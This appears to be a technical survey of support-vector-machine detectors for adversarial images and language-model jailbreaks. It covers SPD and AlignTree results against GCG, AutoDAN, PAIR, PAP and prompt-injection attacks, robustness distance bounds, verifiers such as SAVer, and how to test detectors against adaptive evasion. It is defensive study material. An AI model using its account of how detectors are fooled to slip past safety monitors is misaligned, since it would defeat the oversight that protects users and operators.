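
For AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, each stage of the cascade is set to keep 97% of the adversarial images it receives, so five stages keep about 86%. A longer cascade clears more normal images, but each added stage can also wrongly clear adversarial ones.

The cascade was right 83.4% of the time with AlexNet and 90.7% with VGG-16, a deeper network. The test had 5,000 normal and 2,000 adversarial images, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 71% of the time. Accuracy rose to 97.3% on a second kind of attack that wasn't used in training, but those images look unnatural even to a person.

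Li and Li report no adaptive test of the cascade. They argue that its statistics don't give an attacker a usable gradient, meaning a direction in which to change the image. Their earlier attempt is a reason for caution. It was a classifier built on directions in activation space along which normal images hardly vary, and it reached 99% accuracy. But they found that an attacker who knew about it could easily remove the traces it relied on, because those directions contribute almost nothing to the network's answer.

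An even simpler design uses only the final class scores. In *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores*, Uelwer, Michels and De Candido (2021) trained a Gaussian-kernel SVM on the ten scores of classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The SVM's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and altered images ranged from 72.6% to 98.7%, depending on the network and the attack. The weakest results were for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the image in a single step. But Uelwer and colleagues had set this attack to succeed only half the time, and the networks still classified about 40% of the altered images correctly, so many of the detector's apparent misses may be failed attacks.

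Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, avoided this problem by keeping only altered images that the network got wrong. They gave a linear SVM the 2,048 activations of the last hidden layer and the sorted softmax probabilities. Their abstract reports an AUC of 0.973 on CIFAR-10 for all kinds of erroneous input, including blurred photographs, images of unknown classes and ordinary mistakes. That result came from a network specially trained on unfamiliar images, and the AUC with an ordinary network was 0.969. SVMs trained and tested on one attack at a time scored between 0.980 and 1.0.

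*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) presents ENAD, a detector that includes a one-class SVM for each of four layers. Each SVM learns the normal range of activations from the classifier's training images, and a logistic regression then weights the layers' scores. On two networks and three image datasets, the AUC of the SVM part alone was above 0.99 for FGSM but ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's boundary. The full ENAD adds two other distance measures. It had the best AUC in 22 of 24 comparisons, usually by a small amount.

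Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that ten published detectors of adversarial images failed against adaptive attacks. The three later image detectors have not been tested this way. Uelwer and colleagues tested theirs only against attacks on the classifier. Craighero and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, although they expect a mixed ensemble to be hard to fool. Gorbett and Blanchard say that an attack on the hidden features would probably defeat their SVM. The three detectors' high scores therefore measure performance only against attackers who don't know that a detector exists.

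### The first tokens of a language model's answer

Unlike someone altering an image, a jailbreak attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, but the jailbreak may still leave a trace when the model starts to answer. Candogan, Wu and colleagues found in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) that a model's answer to a harmless prompt usually has one or two likely first tokens, while its answer to a jailbreak has more.

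The SPD detector takes the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the answer and computes $-\log p$ for each, giving 250 features. If the two most likely first tokens have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.01, their features are 0.03 and 4.6. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the features are 0.9 and 1.2. A Gaussian-kernel SVM learns which patterns in these features go with attacks. "Single-pass" means that the model runs on the prompt only once, but SPD has to wait for the first five tokens before it can decide whether to block the answer.

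Candogan and colleagues tested four kinds of attack. GCG adds an optimised string to a harmful request, AutoDAN evolves a readable introduction, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request, and PAP uses persuasion. They kept only prompts that had succeeded against the target model. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and QNLI, a set of factual questions.

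| Model | GCG caught | AutoDAN caught | PAIR caught | PAP caught | AlpacaEval flagged | QNLI flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 99.8% | 100% | – | – | 0.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 | 98% | – | 85% | – | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Vicuna | 99% | 95.8% | 79.3% | 84% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 98% | – | – | 13% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 100% | – | – | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.3% | – | 71% | – | 16.5% | 10.8% |

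The Llama 2 results are excellent, and other defences raised far more false alarms. Asking Llama 2 to judge its own answers caught nearly every attack but flagged 30.5% of the AlpacaEval prompts. The comparison between models is less certain. The GPT-4 results come from only 40 attacks, so 60% for GCG means nine out of 15. Only the five most likely tokens were available from the GPT models, so SPD had to use five tokens at 25 positions. When Candogan and colleagues applied the same limit to the other models, detection fell from 93.7% to 78.9% on Vicuna but barely changed on Llama 2.

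If one in 1,000 prompts were an attack, the Vicuna detector would raise about 126 false alarms for every true one, a ratio no better than Mirror's.

SPD works best on models that are good at refusing. On Llama 2, it caught 96.6% of attacks with a single training example of each kind. On Vicuna, it needed 200 examples of most kinds to catch 93.7%. Candogan and colleagues conclude that SPD needs fewer examples for better-aligned models. This is probably because SPD partly detects when a model's output probabilities are split between answering and refusing, a signal that would be weaker when the model strongly favors answering.

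The rates in the table come from fixed prompts designed to fool the language models, with no attempt to evade the SVM. Candogan and colleagues study adaptive attacks in an appendix, but the rates in the table don't reflect that study. The attack set called "Adaptive" in their generalisation test comes from earlier work and was adapted to language models, not to the SVM. The table is therefore best read as a measure of how well SPD recognises known attacks.

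### Activations from many layers

An SVM can classify a prompt from the activations the prompt produces, before the model answers. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) does this in three steps.

1. They train a separate Gaussian-kernel SVM for every layer and for each of eight token positions, the first three and last five of the prompt. A model with 32 layers needs 256 SVMs.
2. They measure each SVM's accuracy on held-out prompts and keep half as many SVMs as the model has layers, so 16 in this case. They convert each score to a probability with *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. To get training data for the next step, they use five-fold cross-validation, so that no SVM supplies a probability for a prompt it has trained on.
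3. They pass these probabilities to a small random forest. The forest also receives one number per layer for the *refusal direction*, a direction in activation space along which harmful and harmless prompts differ and which affects whether the model refuses.

The forest's threshold maximises

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{PR}{\beta^2 P + R},$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall and $\beta = 0.2$. This setting strongly favours precision. A detector with 99% precision and 50% recall gets 0.95, while one with 90% precision and 95% recall gets only 0.90. It is a reasonable choice if false alarms are costly, but the owner has to accept that many attacks may pass. The base-rate problem applies to this threshold too.

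The table gives Goren and colleagues' results for two sets of attacks. It shows the *attack success rate*, the share of prompts that still produce a harmful answer, so lower is better. MalwareGen contains requests for malicious code, and PromptInject contains attempts to override the model's instructions. "Linear" is AlignTree with linear SVMs.

| Model and attack | No detector | Refusal direction only | Gaussian SVMs only | Linear | AlignTree |
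|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MalwareGen | 91% | 89% | 33% | 61% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PromptInject | 50% | 52% | 46% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MalwareGen | 9% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PromptInject | 43% | 44% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MalwareGen | 24% | 21% | 26% | 8% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-12B, PromptInject | 50% | 54% | 37% | 29% | 40% |

The small Qwen model complied with 91% of the malware requests, but AlignTree reduced that to 4% using the model's activations. Evidently, a model's activations can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model complies with it. So although SPD appears to depend on the model's hesitation, not every internal detector does.

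AlignTree does much worse on PromptInject, probably because of its training data. The SVMs learned to separate plainly harmful requests from ordinary instructions. An order to ignore earlier instructions need not contain anything harmful, so the SVMs may classify it as ordinary. Corll found the same confusion between harmful requests and injections in public datasets, and using internal features doesn't correct it.

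Small differences in the table mean little. A detector that only blocks prompts can't make more attacks succeed, yet Gemma's attack success rate rose from 50% to 54% with the refusal direction alone. The measurements probably have at least four percentage points of noise, perhaps because a language model judged the answers.

AlignTree also reduced PAIR's success from 51% to 6% on Qwen and from 36% to 10% on Gemma, though the random forest had trained on other examples of PAIR. On four sets of harmless questions, AlignTree refused no more often than the unprotected models. However, these questions test common sense and science and look nothing like attacks.

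As with SPD, the main results use fixed prompts. In an appendix, Goren and colleagues add a white-box attack, which requires access to the model. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed this attack to overcome a language model's own refusals. An attack that predates a detector is adaptive only if someone changes it to target that detector, so the success rates in the table don't set an upper limit on what an attacker who knows about the detector could achieve.

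### Which layer to read

No layer is best for every network. With AlexNet, Li and Li got steadily better results from later layers, with accuracy rising from 57.5% to 79.0%. With VGG-16, an early layer gave their best result, 84.1%, and the later ones mostly gave about 74%. The best layer also depends on the attack. In one of the networks that Craighero and colleagues tested, the middle layers were best for detecting FGSM on all three datasets, but the last layer was best for the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps.

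Combining layers avoids having to choose one, but the weights can depend too much on the attacks used to fit them. When Craighero and colleagues tuned ENAD on FGSM alone and tested it on BIM, its AUC fell in one case from 0.99 to 0.60. The one-class SVMs on their own still reached 0.96, but one of the other two measures in the ensemble had dropped to 0.31, worse than chance, and evidently pulled the result down. Anyone who combines several signals should test the combination on an attack that wasn't used to choose the weights.

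AlignTree selects the best 16 of 256 SVMs, and luck may explain part of their lead over the rest, as with Corll's search over settings. The owner therefore needs a third set of prompts to measure the final detector.

### Linear or Gaussian

A linear SVM can treat either high or low values of a feature as more suspicious, but not both, which is a problem when attacks lie on both sides of normal. Gorbett and Blanchard had this problem when they trained one linear SVM on all their erroneous images. Correctly classified images had an average top probability of 80% to 86% on the two larger datasets. Most erroneous sets had a lower top probability, but those from projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of BIM, were near 100%. The combined SVM missed the PGD images, and they recommend a separate model for them.

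An SVM with a Gaussian kernel can enclose the normal range and flag inputs on either side. Tests by Uelwer and colleagues, which compared their SVM with a threshold on the gap between the two highest class scores, suggest how much this can help. On VGG19, the threshold reached 85.2% accuracy for BIM and 89.9% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a very small change. With both attacks in the same test, the threshold's accuracy fell to 67.4%, while the SVM reached 89.9%. This is probably because the Carlini-Wagner attack stops close to the classifier's boundary and leaves a small gap, while BIM goes well past it and creates a large one, so no single threshold can separate both from normal images.

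The advantage of nonlinear kernels is less clear with thousands of features. Gorbett and Blanchard found that linear SVMs generalised better than other kernels on their 2,058 features, and AlignTree's results are mixed. Switching to linear SVMs raised the success rate of malware requests on Qwen from 4% to 61%, but lowered that of PromptInject on Gemma from 40% to 29%. The easiest way to choose is to train both linear and nonlinear SVMs on the network in question.

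Gorbett and Blanchard trained linear SVMs to tell different kinds of erroneous image apart, and several pairs gave an AUC of 1.0, which they take as a benefit of high-dimensional features. Such features also make it easier to learn shortcuts such as the one Fomin found, recognising the dataset instead of the attack, so the owner should again test on whole datasets left out of training.

### Labelled attacks or normal data only

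An ordinary two-class SVM may learn to detect only one kind of attack. Candogan and colleagues trained SPD for Vicuna on different attacks and measured how many of the others it caught.

| Attack in the test | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR | Trained on GCG and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| PAIR | 5.3% | 0% | 82.7% | 70.7% |
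| PAP | 36% | 2.5% | 84% | 68% |

PAIR and PAP both rely on fluent rewording, and training the SVM on PAIR was enough for it to detect PAP. Training on GCG did not help it detect AutoDAN. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the owner needs an example of each broad type of attack, but not of every attack. They don't see this as a serious drawback, because retraining the SVM takes only seconds. However, the owner can retrain it only once a new type of attack is known, and until then the detector may miss every instance of that type.

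For ENAD, Craighero and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose the settings of their one-class SVMs and to weight the layers, even though a one-class SVM learns only from normal inputs. When they used only FGSM for this, the AUC for detecting DeepFool fell from 0.96 to 0.75 in the worst case, although in other cases it hardly changed. An owner with no attack examples must choose the settings from normal data alone, for example by fixing the share of normal inputs that the detector may flag, and can't expect to match ENAD's published figures.

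Feature preparation matters especially for one-class SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, because they depend on distances. If a few activations vary much more than the rest, they dominate the distance. Craighero and colleagues therefore *whiten* the activations, rescaling them so that every independent direction has the same variance. In one test this raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.90. Whitening gives more influence to the directions in which normal inputs hardly vary, where many attacks leave traces. Li and Li found that an informed attacker could remove traces of this kind.

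### Rejecting inputs unlike the training data

A third possibility is to let the classifier decline to answer. In a *reject option*, each class has its own SVM, and the system rejects an input if none of the scores is high enough. A Gaussian kernel suits this well. Suppose a class has the score

$$f(x) = 1.5\,e^{-d^2} - 0.5,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the class's only support vector, and the system accepts scores above zero. An input at distance 1 scores 0.05 and just passes. From about distance 3 onwards, only the offset of −0.5 is left. If every class behaves like this, the system rejects anything far from all of them. A linear score does the opposite, since it keeps growing as an input moves away from the boundary on the positive side.

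The method takes a lot of computation when the system has to compare every input with many stored examples at several layers. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) reduces this by replacing the stored examples with a small, fixed number of learned reference points. The system's owner can then choose how much computing time to use on each input.

Distance in activation space is an imperfect measure of whether an input is adversarial. An attacker can avoid rejection by bringing the activations close to those of normal inputs, and harmless inputs can be rejected because they are unlike the training data. SPD has no separate reject option, but its Vicuna version still flagged 67.6% of the prompts in a set of harmless programming tasks that it had not trained on. After Candogan and colleagues added 200 training examples from each of two new harmless datasets, the rate fell to 8.6%. False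 alarms are likely to jump similarly whenever users start sending a new kind of request.

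## Measuring how far an input lies from the boundary

A detector's score shows which side of the boundary an input is on, but not how easily an attacker can move it across, because multiplying the weights and the offset by ten multiplies every score by ten without moving the boundary. A better measure is the input's *distance*, the size of the smallest change that brings its score to the threshold. An owner who knows the distance of every test attack can calculate the recall at any budget, because an attack at distance 0.5 evades detection once the budget reaches 0.5. An exact formula gives the distance for a linear SVM, but the owner of a kernel SVM can usually find only upper and lower bounds.

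### The formula for a linear boundary

A change $\delta$ turns the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ into $f(x) + w \cdot \delta$. With the threshold at zero, the attacker needs $w \cdot \delta$ to cancel the whole score. *Hölder's inequality* limits how much a change of a given size can do:

$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \lVert w \rVert_q\, \lVert \delta \rVert_p, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

Here $\lVert w \rVert_q$ is the *dual norm*, the largest score change that a budget of 1 can cause. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the maximum norm and the sum norm are each other's. Cancelling the score therefore takes a change of at least

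$$\text{distance} = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert_q}.$$

Some change always achieves this, so the formula is exact. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives it as the linear case of a more general bound.

For $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -10$ and the input $x = (4, 3)$, the score is $12 + 12 - 10 = 14$.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of $w$ | Distance | Smallest change | New input |
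|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ | 2.8 | (−1.68, −2.24) | (2.32, 0.76) |
| Maximum | $3 + 4 = 7$ | 2 | (−2, −2) | (2, 1) |
| Sum | $\max(3, 4) = 4$ | 3.5 | (0, −3.5) | (4, −0.5) |

All three new inputs score exactly zero. Under the Euclidean norm, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is proportional to the weights. Under the maximum norm, the smallest change shifts every feature by the same amount, and under the sum norm it shifts only the feature with the largest weight. Su, Li and Cui (2022) prove the Euclidean case for SVMs in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*. They add a tiny overshoot because the class of an input exactly on the boundary is ambiguous.

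The change in the last row is impossible if the features are counts, because a message can't contain −0.5 fake system lines. The sender would have to remove all three lines, which lowers the score by 12, and then reduce the first feature by two thirds, for a total change of 3.67. If the sender can remove only whole items, the total is 4. Such restrictions can't reduce the distance, so the formula still gives a valid minimum. Hein and Andriushchenko refine the formula for features that must stay between 0 and 1, such as pixel brightness.

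Su and colleagues point out that one fixed change, pointing against $w$, is the best choice for all flagged inputs. In the example, a change of Euclidean size 3 in that direction gets every flagged input with a distance below 3 past the detector. It can't turn benign inputs into false alarms, because it lowers every score.

### Why many small weights make a detector fragile

Two example linear SVMs have weights with the same Euclidean norm, 1.4. The first has two weights of 0.99. The second has 784 weights of magnitude 0.05, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. An input with a score of 1 is 0.71 from either boundary in the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm, it is 0.51 from the first boundary and 0.026 from the second, because the distance is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights, which is 1.98 for the first SVM and 39.2 for the second. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a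 change of 0.026 is less than seven of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale image.

Each pixel moves the score by only about 0.0013, but the attacker can choose the direction of every change so that all 784 contributions add up. With $n$ weights of equal size, the maximum-norm distance is the Euclidean distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Standard SVM training widens the Euclidean margin, so it offers no particular protection against small changes to every pixel. Training with a robust hinge loss can instead penalise the dual of the maximum norm, which is the sum of the absolute weights.

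Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.04, because most of the contributions cancel. A detector can therefore pass a noise test easily and still fail against a deliberate change that moves the score 28 times as far.

Su and colleagues recount a disagreement about what causes adversarial examples in neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described them in these networks, attributed them to the networks' strong nonlinearity, while Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the networks' nearly linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces. The 784-weight example is purely linear, so this kind of fragility doesn't require curvature, though that doesn't settle what causes it in a particular network.

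The argument also assumes that an attacker can change every feature slightly, which is realistic for pixels but not for Mirror's character n-grams. Each of those features is 0 or 1, so a maximum-norm budget below 1 allows no change and a budget of 1 allows any message. The sum norm is more useful because it counts the n-grams that appear or disappear. If the largest weight is 0.5 and a message scores 2, at least four n-grams have to change for it to reach the boundary. A single edit might be enough, because replacing one character can remove up to 12 runs of three to five characters and create up to 12 others.

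### Estimating the distance for a kernel SVM

With a nonlinear kernel, the gradient of the score varies across the input space, and the boundary can curve or consist of several separate pieces. The smallest change that reaches the boundary still minimises $\lVert \delta \rVert$ subject to $f(x + \delta) = 0$, but this problem can have several local minima, and no general formula gives the global minimum.

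A common shortcut is to *linearise* the score, treating it as a straight line near the input. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which is the slope at the input, then takes the place of $w$:

$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_q}.$$

The one-support-vector score from the reject-option example, $f(x) = 1.5\,e^{-d^2} - 0.5$, is simple enough to compare the linearised estimate with the true distance. With two features, its boundary is a circle of radius 1.048 around the support vector. An input at $d = 1$ is 0.048 from the boundary, and linearising gives 0.047. At $d = 3$ the true distance is 1.95, but linearising gives about 450 because the score is almost flat there. Moving the input that far towards the support vector would carry it past and out the other side, where the score is again about −0.5. At the support vector the slope is zero, so linearising gives no estimate.

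A linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is useful close to the boundary but can be very wrong elsewhere. DeepFool takes a step based on the linear estimate, recalculates the slope and repeats. This often corrects the error but doesn't guarantee finding the smallest change to the input that crosses the boundary.

Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, try to solve the curved problem directly. For an input with a positive score, they look for the shortest change $r$ that brings the score down to $-\varepsilon$, just past the boundary. The shortest change must satisfy

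$$2r + \mu \nabla f(x + r) = 0, \qquad f(x + r) = -\varepsilon, \qquad \mu > 0.$$

These are the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker* (KKT) conditions. The first equation requires the change to run along the slope at its end point, so it meets the boundary at a right angle. The second requires the change to end at the right score. An input with $n$ features gives $n + 1$ equations in $n + 1$ unknowns, which Su and Li solve with a standard solver.

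With a large enough $\varepsilon$, around $10^{-5}$, the change reversed the SVM's decision on all 366 handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, for linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels. It also reversed a Gaussian SVM's decision on all 4,038 CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and trucks. With a linear kernel, the changes shown as examples matched those from the exact formula.

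These results don't establish Su and Li's claim that their changes are the smallest possible. For the input at $d = 1$ in the circle example, the KKT conditions hold both at the near side of the circle, 0.048 away, and at the far side, 2.05 away. Both changes reverse the decision, so we can't tell from a success rate of 100% which one the solver found. Su and Li note that the problem may be nonconvex and that the smallest change is only one of the changes that satisfy the conditions.

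Any successful change gives an *upper bound* on the distance, because the smallest successful change can't be larger. A failed search gives no bound, since a better search might succeed. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) estimate distances by running a strong attack with different limits on the size of the change, repeatedly halving the interval between a limit at which the attack succeeds and one at which it fails. They tested 388 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset in the same format as MNIST. For the median image, fooling a kernel classifier trained with logistic loss took a larger change than fooling either of two neural networks trained to withstand attacks.

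That comparison depends on the attack working equally well on both kinds of model. A Gaussian kernel can leave large areas where the score is nearly flat, as at $d = 3$ above, and an attack that follows the gradient may stall there. Inputs would then seem further from the kernel classifier's boundary than they are. To check for this problem, Yadav and colleagues also ran attacks that don't use gradients.

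### A guaranteed distance for the Gaussian kernel

A *certified lower bound* is a size below which no change can reverse the decision, whatever method the attacker uses. For a Gaussian kernel, one such bound comes from the kernel's feature space, where the SVM is linear and the kernel is a dot product. If $\phi(x)$ is the position of input $x$ there, the squared distance between $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ is

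$$k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x') = 2 - 2e^{-\gamma d^2},$$

where $d$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the inputs.

The other ingredient is the *function norm* $N$, which is the length of the SVM's weight vector in the feature space. It can be calculated from the support vectors:

$$N^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j y_i y_j\, k(x_i, x_j).$$

As in the linear case, the score can't change by more than the length of the weight vector times the distance moved:

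$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le N \sqrt{2 - 2e^{-\gamma d^2}}.$$

To reverse the decision, the left side must be at least $|f(x)|$. Squaring both sides and solving for $d$ gives

$$d \ge \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\bigl(1 - f(x)^2/(2N^2)\bigr)}{\gamma}}.$$

With $f(x) = 1$, $N = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the fraction $f^2/(2N^2)$ is $1/18$. The logarithm term is 0.0572, dividing by 0.5 gives 0.114, and the square root is about 0.34. No change with a Euclidean size below 0.34 can reverse this decision. (If $|f(x)|$ is at least $\sqrt{2}N$, the formula breaks down because no change of any size can reverse the decision. The offset $b$ is then so large that the detector gives every input the same label.)

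*A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same link between function norm and slope to bound the test error of neural networks under attack. It notes that the norm is generally hard to approximate well for such models. An SVM's owner can compute the norm, but the resulting lower bound on an input's distance from the boundary can still be too small to be useful.

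A large $N$ is the most common reason the guarantee is much smaller than the distance an attacker must actually move the input. Suppose a detector has 1,000 support vectors, each with $\alpha = 1$, so far apart that their similarities are close to zero. Then $N$ is about 32, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ an input with a score of 1 gets a guarantee of only 0.03. The attacker would actually have to move it roughly halfway to the other class. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the guarantee further if $N$ stays the same.

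The number of features also matters if the budget is in the maximum norm. A change of Euclidean size 0.03, spread equally over all 784 pixels, changes each pixel by only about 0.001, which is less than one brightness step. Even the more favourable guarantee of 0.34 from the worked example allows only about three steps per pixel.

The function norm reflects the whole score function, including steep parts that may be nowhere near the input. Hein and Andriushchenko use only the steepest slope in the input's surroundings. For any radius $R$,

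$$\text{distance} \ge \min\left(R,\ \frac{|f(x)|}{\max_{\lVert y - x \rVert_p \le R} \lVert \nabla f(y) \rVert_q}\right).$$

A small $R$ directly limits the guarantee, while a large $R$ weakens it by including steeper parts of the function, so the owner tries several values and keeps the best result. The circle example shows how much this can improve the guarantee.

| Distance from support vector | True distance to boundary | Function-norm bound | Local-slope bound |
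|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.24 | 1.38 |

The local bound is better in all three cases, and much better at a distance of 3. But the steepest slope, which is easy to find with one support vector, is hard to find with thousands. For the Gaussian kernel, Hein and Andriushchenko bound the contribution of each pair of training points separately and add up the worst cases, although different pairs may reach their worst cases at different inputs. They acknowledge that the guarantee is not very tight. It also takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 support vectors form about 50 million pairs.

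### Verifying all the changes within a budget

Often the owner only needs to know whether any change up to a fixed size can reverse the decision. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) answer this with *abstract interpretation*, a technique from software verification that runs a calculation on a whole set of inputs at once. Their tool, SAVer, calculates a range that is certain to contain every score those changes could produce. If the range lies entirely on one side of the threshold, none of them can reverse the decision.

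The simplest version uses intervals. Take the linear example again, with a maximum-norm budget of 1. The features $(4, 3)$ become the intervals $[3, 5]$ and $[2, 4]$, and the score becomes

$$3 \cdot [3, 5] + 4 \cdot [2, 4] - 10 = [7, 21].$$

Every score is positive, so no change within the budget gets this input past the detector. With a budget of 2, the range is $[0, 28]$, so the input can just reach the boundary, which matches the distance formula. For linear SVMs with two classes, this method always gives the exact answer if it uses the weights $w$ rather than the sum over support vectors.

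Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds when a variable appears more than once in an expression. If $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, it gives $[-2, 2]$ for $x - x$, which is always 0, because it treats the two occurrences as independent. A kernel SVM uses every feature once per support vector, so the error can become very large.

SAVer reduces this error with *reduced affine forms*, which keep track of where each variation came from. In one of Ranzato and Zanella's examples, an SVM with a degree-2 polynomial kernel and four support vectors classifies the point $(5, 1)$, and each coordinate may change by 1. The tool writes the coordinates as $5 + e_1$ and $1 + e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ lie between −1 and 1. For the support vector $(8, 7)$, the dot product is $47 + 8e_1 + 7e_2$, which the kernel then squares:

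$$2209 + 752e_1 + 658e_2 + (8e_1 + 7e_2)^2.$$

The last term lies between 0 and 225. SAVer replaces it with $112.5 + 112.5e_r$, where $e_r$ is a separate error variable, also between −1 and 1, that collects all such approximations. The $e_1$ and $e_2$ terms from different support vectors can still cancel when the tool adds them up. The final range of scores is 0.20 to 3.07, which is entirely positive, so the decision is safe. Plain intervals give −9.23 to 12.74, which includes both signs and so can't show that the decision is safe.

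If the range is inconclusive, a kernel SVM might or might not be vulnerable, because the range may include scores that no real input produces. Intervals occasionally give a tighter limit at one end, so SAVer also calculates a range with intervals and keeps the overlap of the two ranges. It rounds the limits outwards so that small numerical errors can't invalidate a proof.

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on digit images that the SVMs classified correctly. The table compares the share of these images that SAVer proved robust with the results of another verifier, DeepPoly, on two neural networks. One of the networks was trained on deliberately altered images, a method called *adversarial training*. All the models were tested on the first 100 MNIST test images, and Ranzato and Zanella took the network figures from published charts.

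| Largest change per pixel | Gaussian SVM | Degree-9 polynomial SVM | Network with adversarial training | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

The Gaussian SVM's result is strong because it holds against every possible attack within the budget. But it comes from only 100 images, so it is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The comparison with the networks is harder to interpret because the verifiers differ. For the ordinary network, DeepPoly proved 10% of the images safe, but an unknown share of the other 90% may be safe too.

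SAVer proved fewer images safe when the SVM had more training data, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. But more training data usually also means more support vectors, and each one adds to the verifier's approximation error, which may explain some of the decline.

Verification with SAVer takes a few milliseconds per image with intervals and at most half a second with affine forms. An owner could therefore check thousands of test inputs in under an hour.

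Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, showed that some of the cases SAVer left inconclusive were safe. Their tool, SDVer, looks for the lowest margin that any allowed change to the input can produce. It writes the SVM as a small neural network, in which each layer's output must equal a function of the layer before. It then lets the search violate these equations, but adds each violation, multiplied by a weight, to the margin. The search can still satisfy every equation, which adds nothing to the margin, so the lowest total can't exceed the true lowest margin, whatever the weights are. If SDVer finds weights for which the lowest total is positive, the decision is safe.

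Liu and colleagues compared the two tools on four pairs of classes, such as the digits 4 and 9, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. With linear kernels the results were identical, as expected, since SAVer is exact for those kernels. With polynomial kernels SDVer did as well as SAVer or slightly better, and with Gaussian kernels it proved clearly more images safe. SDVer is no faster than SAVer and only handles SVMs with two classes, which is enough for a detector.

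Later work has extended certification to other threats. For example, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) certifies kernel SVMs against changed training labels rather than changed inputs.

### Using upper and lower bounds together

For a kernel SVM, the most informative test combines an attack with a verifier. Suppose a detector flags all 100 attacks in a test set. For a given budget, a verifier proves that 70 of them can't evade the detector, and an attack gets 20 others past it. The remaining 10 are undecided, so recall under attack is between 70% and 80%. The attack alone would give a figure of 80%, and the verifier alone would give 70%. If the gap is large, the owner can run a stronger attack or a more precise verifier on the undecided inputs.

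Both figures apply only to changes in the features that the SVM receives. In the experiments with SAVer and SDVer, those features were pixels, which an attacker can change directly. The features for an SVM like AlignTree's are a language model's activations, and a small edit to the prompt may move them far outside the verified region. A guarantee for the activations would protect against changes to the prompt only if the owner could also prove a limit on how far those changes can move the activations.

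## Testing the detector against deliberate evasion

The owner of a detector has to simulate an attacker to measure how well it works against senders who are trying to get past it, because a test on held-out attacks doesn't show this. In their 2014 chapter on SVM security, Biggio and colleagues set out a procedure in which the owner describes an attacker, works out that attacker's best changes, applies them to the test data and measures the detector again. The owner then repeats the test for attackers who know more or can change more.

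### Describing the attacker

A description of the attacker starts with a goal, which may be to get one particular input past the detector or to get any input past it. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker wants the lowest possible score, not just one below the threshold. The detector's owner could catch inputs that barely pass by lowering the threshold a little, but an input with a very low score would still get through.

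The attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned weights, or the detector's decisions on inputs sent to it. The worst case is an attacker with *full knowledge* of the trained detector. An attacker with *limited knowledge* knows the features and the algorithm but has to collect similar data and train a copy of the detector, called a *surrogate*. Biggio and colleagues note that security tests often assume at least this much knowledge, because a detector that is safe only while its design stays secret may fail badly once the design is discovered. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even an outsider who knows only what a detector is for can guess roughly what data it learned from and which kinds of change might affect it.

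Finally, the owner decides which inputs the attacker can change, which features of them, and by how much. The usual limit on a change is a maximum size, measured in some norm. The owner should also add any rule that real inputs obey, for example that a count can't be negative or that two features always change together.
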